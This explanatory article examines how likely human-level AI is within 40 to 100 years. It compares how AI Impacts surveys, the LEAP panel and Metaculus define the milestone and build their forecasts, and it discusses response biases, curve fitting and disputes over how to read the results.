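# How likely is human-level artificial general intelligence within the next 40 to 100 years?

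## What counts as human-level AI, and what the forecasts measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Older AI systems could do little beyond a narrow task such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Building AGI has been an aim of AI research since the field began, but researchers disagree about the timing. Some say it already exists, others say it won't exist within the next 40 years (by 2066) or 100 years (by 2126), and some doubt that anyone will ever build it.

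Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. Prominent forecasts give the years 2030, 2047, 2050 and 2116 for four different events, and the year 2050 holds only on an assumption that is easy to miss.

### Five thresholds

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the third in a series that began in 2016, uses two of the thresholds in its questions to AI researchers. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The other is full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines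 that do it better and more cheaply than people.

The researchers' combined answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 but of FAOL only in 2116. This gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gap to FAOL requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the FAOL question concerns only whether such machines could exist, though respondents may have assumed that adoption was required. The review also gives an older, much less demanding definition of HLMI, under which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human.

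The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and proven forecasters who answer regular questionnaires, uses a third threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals in 2025, so the threshold does not rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

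The last two come from a public forecasting site. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is the older title of a question that now concerns "weakly general" AI. It asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass as human in a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell person from machine
- score 90% on sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve
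- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The site's harder question is about the "first general" AI system. According to a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, score highly on a broad knowledge exam and on interview-level programming problems, and have the robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

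| Threshold | Physical work? | Limit on cost? | Deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes, every task | Cheaper than people | No |
| FAOL | Yes, every occupation | Cheaper than people | No, machines need only be possible |
| LEAP's AGI | No | At most 5 times human cost | Must be on sale |
| "Weakly general" AI | No | None | No, a public demonstration or credible claim will do |
| "First general" AI | Yes, one model car | None | No, a public demonstration or credible claim will do |

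None of the five requires that employers replace anyone. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes an economy. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so AI may not repeat that lag. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both turn out right. The review attributes only some of the disagreement to definitions, and finds that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

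### How present systems work

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that derives a program's rules from examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. Most current systems apply this procedure to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of parameters. In training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

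A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. To predict the next line of a physics solution, a model needs something that works like knowledge of physics, and the same is true for law, French and computer code. Training on this one task can therefore produce a wide range of skills. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems step by step.

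Scaling means giving such a system more computation (compute), data and parameters without changing the basic method. Prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve as these inputs grow, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly similar fraction of the reducible error. The curve is a poor guide to which tasks a larger model will be able to do. ixbt.com's *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Genewein writes that a shortage of good data, shrinking returns from larger models and the limits of physical infrastructure could slow this growth. He considers present models still weak at learning continuously and forming fundamentally new concepts, and researchers have not agreed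 whether further development of the same designs will fix that.

The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 are very uneven. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, developed with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified all 17 million lines of the proof with software that checks each logical step. Alpöge directed the project but has said that Claude often "outpaced" him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the argument. Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind, said the same month that AI models increasingly help to build their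 successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). But the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also records a reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Of the thresholds above, LeCun's examples matter a great deal to HLMI and FAOL and hardly at all to LEAP's definition.

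### How to read a forecast

A full forecast is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so it never falls. The median year is where the curve crosses 50%. The crowd's August 2025 curve for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) reached 25% at January 2026, 50% at April 2027 and 75% at June 2030. It put 2.3% of the probability after the year 2200, which has to include the chance that the event never happens. A curve may level off short of 100%, and if it levels off below 50% it has no median.

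News reports mostly give only the median, which isn't enough to tell how likely human-level AI is by 2066 or 2126. For example, Ruth, an invented forecaster, thinks that progress is steady and that we know how much work remains. Karl, also invented, thinks that present methods will either reach human-level AI soon or prove to lack something nobody knows how to supply.

| Chance of AGI | by 2035 | by 2050 | by 2066 | by 2100 | by 2126 | never |
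|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15% | 50% | 85% | 97% | 98% | 1% |
| Karl | 35% | 50% | 56% | 62% | 65% | 30% |

Ruth and Karl would both tell a reporter "2050". But Ruth gives a 15% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2066, and Karl gives 44%. For 2126, the figures are 2% and 35%. Karl nevertheless gives a higher chance than Ruth does that AGI will arrive in the near term.

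Suppose the reporter now asks Ruth and Karl for a conditional forecast of when AGI will arrive if it arrives before 2100. Each gives the year when their probability of AGI reaches half of its 2100 value. Ruth's reaches that point, 48.5%, in about 2049, and Karl's reaches his, 31%, in about 2034. Karl's date is 15 years earlier, even though he thinks AGI may well never come and Ruth is almost sure it will, because the forecast requires him to assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

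LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that they will and, if they do, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. The other 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI ever, and the case where AGI exists but most panellists don't agree that it does.

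Respondents to the HLMI question were also told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, which excludes a war or collapse that halts research. Half of them gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, so their answers extend only to 2063. The other half named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the resulting curves. A cumulative gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it can represent someone who believes HLMI will never come only as someone who expects it very late. Much of what the average implies about 2126 comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

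### The main positions

One camp expects AGI within a few years. Sarma and colleagues report that leaders of the top AI companies are among those who expect it in one to four years. Metaculus forecasts are also early, with medians on 26 October 2026 of September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the "first general" system. People in this camp tend to think that scaling, aided by AI that does AI research, will be enough or nearly enough.

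A second view, reflected in the survey's date for HLMI and LEAP's date for AGI, is that human-level AI is decades away. People who hold this view usually think that something is still missing, such as new methods, reliability or physical skill, and that ordinary research will eventually provide it.

Others expect AGI much later or not at all. The later forecasts include the 2116 median for FAOL, and some argue on philosophical grounds that no computer could ever achieve AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, a result quoted in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. This result does not necessarily support a later date, because a researcher who holds that view could still expect a different approach to succeed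 by 2045. The survey also predates the past year and a half of progress.

Some people think the forecasts are out of date because AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, which leaves little to assess.

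Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes their reasoning. They define general intelligence as real competence in each of many domains. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. They also don't require a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They then consider the kinds of evidence of intelligence that we accept from one another, in rising order of difficulty. They say language models have passed the levels of ordinary conversation and expert performance, with gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. Above these they place revolutionary discoveries, which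 few humans ever make and which they did not claim for the models. The Riemann proof, nine months later, is at least a candidate for such a discovery, though a mathematician steered it. They answer the objection that models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories and biases, and we still call them intelligent.

A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" without distinguishing them. The distinction matters for forecasting because Chen and colleagues compare a model with an individual person, whereas HLMI compares machines with the whole human workforce on price and on every task, including physical ones. Their case is strong for the individual comparison, but someone could accept it in full and still think HLMI is 20 years away.

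On 26 October 2026, Metaculus forecasters were in effect giving about a one in four chance that someone had already publicly described a system that meets the lowest of the five bars, "weakly general" AI. The 25% point of their forecast was 23 September, and the question resolves to the date on which a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judges recognise it only later.

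## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as AI that can carry out most professions at the level of a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports median estimates of a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. At face value, these estimates make human-level AI by 2066 very likely, but AI Impacts has used a more demanding definition of HLMI in its own surveys, which began in 2016, so dates from the two sources are not directly comparable.

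### The AI Impacts rounds

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, surveys people who have recently published in leading AI venues. The first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the project added four more venues and got almost four times as many respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the old ones, so the larger pool doesn't explain why the forecasts changed that year.

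The table shows the year in which each round's combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 75 to 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 104 or 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Two cells contain two dates because publications differ. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts first announced 2059 for HLMI, then got 2060 after cleaning the data and changing some code, according to a footnote in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The FAOL date from the 2016 survey is 2136 in the journal version of that paper and 2138 elsewhere.

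Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (about 20%) took part. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, so the 50% date hardly changed across the three surveys.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. But the researchers barely changed their forecasts for nearer, more concrete achievements. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average.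 Researchers who had learned something definite about the speed of progress would presumably have moved those dates too, so the long-range forecasts seem to depend a good deal on the general mood.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, in "Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers". The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. The answers therefore predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

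The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey round, from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. Forecasts that keep moving in one direction are a bad sign, because a forecaster who expects her next date to be earlier should revise it now. A reader in late 2026 could reasonably guess that a new round would give a date before 2042. The FAOL forecast has moved less consistently, getting later by almost 30 years before it got earlier.

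### From three answers to one curve

Respondents never draw a probability curve or see one. Each of them types three numbers, and AI Impacts does the rest.

Suppose a researcher in 2023 answers that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. (These were the median answers that year among people who got the question in this form.) AI Impacts looks for a gamma distribution that passes as close as possible to the three points. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

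F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. The fitting procedure tries different values of *k* and *θ* until it finds the pair that minimises the sum of the squared errors:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

The best fit for this researcher has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of just under 16 years. The curve then gives 9%, 50% and 89% at the three points, very close to the researcher's answers. It also gives more than 99% after 100 years, although the researcher gave no estimate for the 22nd century.

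A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that where the fit is bad, the procedure tends to match two points and ignore the third. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This happens because the procedure minimises squared error, which counts an error from 90% to 95% as no worse than one from 50% to 55%, although the first halves the remaining doubt. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

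How the curves are combined matters more. For each calendar year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all respondents' curves. The "median year" in the table above is the year when this average reaches 50%, which differs from the date the median respondent would name. People who disagree with the majority have a lot of influence on the average. In the early years, most respondents give a low probability, and a minority with short timelines pulls the average up, which is how the 2023 forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. In the later years, most respondents are nearly certain, and the doubters hold the average down.

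Averaging the years instead would not give a useful forecast, because a few respondents typed enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never". The mean answer for when full automation of labor (FAOL) becomes 90% likely is about a million years, while the median is 100 years. Adamczewski therefore tried using the median respondent's probability in each year instead of the mean. This gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, so the forecast looks more confident. He says he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

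With the original method, his rerun of the 2023 data gives these dates:

| Chance | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 |

His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. On these curves, HLMI has between a 50% and 80% chance of arriving by 2066 and a little over an 80% chance by 2126. FAOL has between a 20% and 50% chance by 2066 and slightly above a 50% chance by 2126.

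The year 2843 reflects a real disagreement among respondents, even though it looks absurd. When Adamczewski plotted their individual probabilities of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100%, with fewer people in between. Few respondents therefore hold the average view, that FAOL has about a 50% chance of happening by the early 22nd century.

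### Dates or probabilities

Half of the respondents give probabilities for set periods (the fixed-years version), and the other half give dates for set probabilities (the fixed-probabilities version). The two sets of answers should produce roughly the same curve.

Researchers' forecasts differ depending on how the question is asked. In 2023, the group asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach fixed probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years later. The group asked how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years reached 50% only by 2057, 34 years later. The fixed-years question also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

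In the fixed-probabilities version, a respondent asked when the chance will reach 90% must assume that it eventually will, and can express doubt only by entering a very large number. In the fixed-years version, respondents can easily answer 0%, and many did. This may explain part of the difference between the versions, but it can't explain all of it, because the difference also appears for milestones that hardly anybody doubts. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% within that time.

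Adamczewski's tables of raw answers need no curve fitting and no averaging. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years (by 2033) | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years (by 2043) | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (by 2063) | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years (by 2073) | not asked | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
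| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The third row is the closest any AI Impacts survey comes to a direct question about 2066. The median answer is 50%, but the answers vary widely, from 10% at the 15th percentile to 95% at the 85th.

Researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the question they were asked. Those asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become 90% likely typically answered 2073, 50 years after the survey, while those asked for the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2073 typically answered 10%. The survey assigned these questions at random to researchers from the same pool.

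### The gap between tasks and occupations

In all four rounds, respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) more than 50 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though occupations consist of tasks and FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

The contradictory answers came from different people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, the two groups should hold the same views on average, so the difference must come from something in the questions. This is the most awkward result in the series for judging whether human-level AI will arrive within 40 years, because the 2024 dates are 2042 for HLMI, well before the 40-year mark of 2066, and 2098 for FAOL, well after it.

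The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the gap the weirdest part of the exercise and asks whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for generations while some human jobs remain beyond it. The researchers' other answers make this harder to believe. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

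Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. The first is that only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science, so people answering about FAOL might have allowed for one. This is a poor explanation, because the fixed-years group gave HLMI an average 55% chance by 2063 and FAOL an average 25% chance by 2073. For disruption alone to account for that gap, researchers would have to think it more likely than not that a catastrophe will hold the technology back for half a century.

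People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" and screen work when they read "task". AI Impacts got this impression when it tested the questions. If it is right, the HLMI date is about intellectual work and the FAOL date includes robots, which would make HLMI the better guide to AGI as most people use the term. But respondents' answers to another question are some evidence against this. Before they dated FAOL, they named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by science with 77 and skilled healthcare with 56. Surgeons and nurses do work with their hands, but in general these researchers weren't thinking of manual trades.

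A third possibility is that respondents assumed FAOL required adoption, despite the question's wording. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an event in the economy, but this explanation is hard to test from the answers.

The last suggestion concerns the order of the questions. The FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then of a job they had picked as one of the last to be automated, and only then of all jobs together. After dating the hardest job they could think of, they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. Without these earlier questions, someone in the HLMI group who read "every task" may well have thought of a typical or impressive task and forgotten the many difficult ones. Question order seems the most likely main cause, because it would produce a gap of decades even among people who read every word carefully.

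If so, the FAOL group thought harder about what "all" involves, which favours the later date. But thinking about examples helps only if the examples are good, and respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work as the last to be automated. AI systems have since made some of their greatest progress there.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, which gives a third estimate. If progress continues at the same rate, the median respondent's area will reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that the 2023 respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, so it somewhat supports the earlier date. But human-level AI requires even the slowest areas to reach that level, and researchers' estimates of how far their areas have come are themselves guesses.

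Adamczewski treats the two questions as two attempts to measure the same thing and pools the answers. With this and his other changes, the 2023 data give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A straight line between the first two points gives roughly 40% by 2066, and the chance by 2126 is above 80%. He also reports that, for 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

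Pooling is a compromise between two answers, at least one of which must be badly wrong. If either group read its question as intended, pooling moves the estimate away from the truth. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the method, but it is still more honest than the usual practice of reporting mainly one answer. He found that reports of the 2023 survey mention the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so the public mostly hears that researchers expect human-level AI in the 2040s and seldom hears that other researchers, asked a differently worded question, said the 2110s.

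### Who answers, and what they know

In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 15% did. In 2024 the response rate was 10%. Critics have objected that such a small share can't represent the field. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that these rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but from it she expects only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

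That is a fair answer to the charge that the survey did worse than others, but it doesn't show that the 85% who didn't respond would have given the same answers. The survey's design is more reassuring on this point. AI Impacts emails each author individually, pays many of them $50 and sends repeated reminders, which bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. On average, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it.

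The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. This guards well against the bias that most of AI Impacts' critics worry about, that people who fear extinction are keener to take part. It guards less well against bias in the forecast dates, because an email about the future of AI progress might appeal most to researchers who expect a lot of it. AI Impacts' best check has the same limit. It compared everyone's answers with those of people who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines, and both groups gave a median 5% risk of extinction or something similar. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% figure, but weak evidence about the 2047 forecast.

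Other biases make the survey's dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everybody else, so a representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample as well, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses, according to Portfolio.hu. The heads of these companies expect AGI within a few years. If their employees even partly agree, their absence makes the survey's dates later than AI researchers as a whole expect. It is unclear whether their absence also makes the dates less accurate, because those employees have seen unreleased systems that academics haven't, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take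 a job building it.

A deeper objection is that knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how they will develop. Grace and colleagues concede in their introduction that the respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Respondents also spend only about 15 minutes on the survey. AI Impacts argues that governments and companies act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are probably better than those of the people in charge. It asks readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

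These forecasts are rough. Rewording the question in a way that shouldn't matter doubles the predicted time to HLMI, and asking about occupations instead of tasks adds at least half a century. Even some forecasts for specific tasks have been badly wrong. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's proof came three years later, though a mathematician directed the work.

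The surveys are better evidence that researchers disagree than they are for any particular date. The 2023 survey had a larger sample than any before it, but individual answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were as scattered as before. This disagreement makes it hard to defend a probability near 0% or near 100% by 2066 on the basis of expert consensus.

### Researchers who say "never" or "already"

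AI Impacts' questions give respondents little opportunity to say that human-level AI is impossible. Some other polls have included more direct questions. In one reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of AI researchers said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The question gave no date. Someone who thinks AGI is very probable could also disagree that it is inevitable, so the 24% is at most an upper limit on the share who expect it never to come.

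A smaller and more recent poll, run online by the news outlet Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026, offered "never" as an answer. All 103 respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% said nobody can build it.

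Only 23 respondents thought AGI exists, and only four thought it impossible. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the share who think AGI exists. This was an online poll by a news outlet of people with some kind of AI publication, a much looser sample than AI Impacts' list of authors. Its bar for AGI is also much lower than HLMI, so it isn't evidence that researchers have moved their HLMI date from 2042 to the present.

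One result in the survey doesn't depend much on the exact percentages. Playtech.ro reports that 52.4% of respondents think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% think current methods are enough and 26.2% think they might be. Yet 66% say that AGI exists or will exist within five years. At least 19 people must therefore have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. Unless they contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists but still requires a breakthrough, these researchers expect the breakthrough by 2031.

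## Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Expert panels, forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms ask the same people new questions over time, or let them revise old answers as news comes in. Each question has a resolution rule, which states in advance what will count as a yes. The forecasts are scored, and many organizers also collect written reasons. This demands more of participants than an AI Impacts survey, where respondents spend about 15 minutes and never learn how accurate they were.

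A survey that draws a new sample each time can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Sarma and colleagues think a fixed panel, which questions the same people each time, may help separate real changes of opinion from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The older Delphi method also questions experts in rounds. They answer anonymously, learn what the group thinks, and answer again.

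Resolution rules, which determine whether a forecast came true, are much harder to write for AGI than for an election. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would use a vote of its panellists, a 2022 tournament would rely on a statement from one philosopher, and Metaculus would use a checklist. The rule affects what the resulting percentages mean.

### LEAP's forecast

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. LEAP also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. In the first three waves of questions, the panellists wrote 1.7 million words to explain their answers.

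A mixed panel like this can test whether a forecast depends mainly on which professions take part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, made 408 comparisons between its groups of experts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. But only 20 of the industry members work for a leading AI company, too few to show much about whether those companies' staff hold different views.

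Individuals disagree a great deal, whatever their profession. Murphy and colleagues find that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. When asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

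The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

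The table multiplies each of the experts' conditional figures by 0.80 to give their overall chance:

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

LEAP's experts give about a 60% chance of AGI within 40 years. They gave no figure for 2126, but it would have to be at least the 80% they gave for the end of this century.

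The 60% is only a rough estimate, because the panellist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members. Ines gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2065, so her overall chance for 2065 is 36%. Tom's answers are 80% and 75%, which give 60%. Wei's are 99% and 50%, which give about 50%. The median answers are 80% and 75%, as in LEAP, but the median overall chance is about 50%. Other combinations of answers with the same medians can put it above 60%. The Institute could remove this error by multiplying each panellist's two answers before taking the median.

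LEAP also tracks how the same people's views change over time. In its first and eighth waves, panellists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, in which electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average ratings rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

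### The trouble with predicting a vote

One of LEAP's early questions caused a dispute about what its panellists had forecast. In 2025 the Institute gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this. But it had asked the panellists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match when 2030 ends, which is a share of panellists rather than the probability of a scenario.

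Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a share of the vote is not a probability. A 2020 forecast that Joe Biden would win 55% of the vote did not mean that he had a 55% chance of becoming president. In Bouchard's other analogy, someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, and neither number is the chance of an eruption.

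Two panellists can predict the same vote share even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Suppose the first gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of her colleagues to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average expected share is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10%, which is 24%. The second gives rapid progress only a 5% chance. He also expects 80% of his colleagues to recognise it if it happens, but he thinks they are excitable and that 21% will choose it even if it doesn't. His average expected share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 21%, which is also about 24%.

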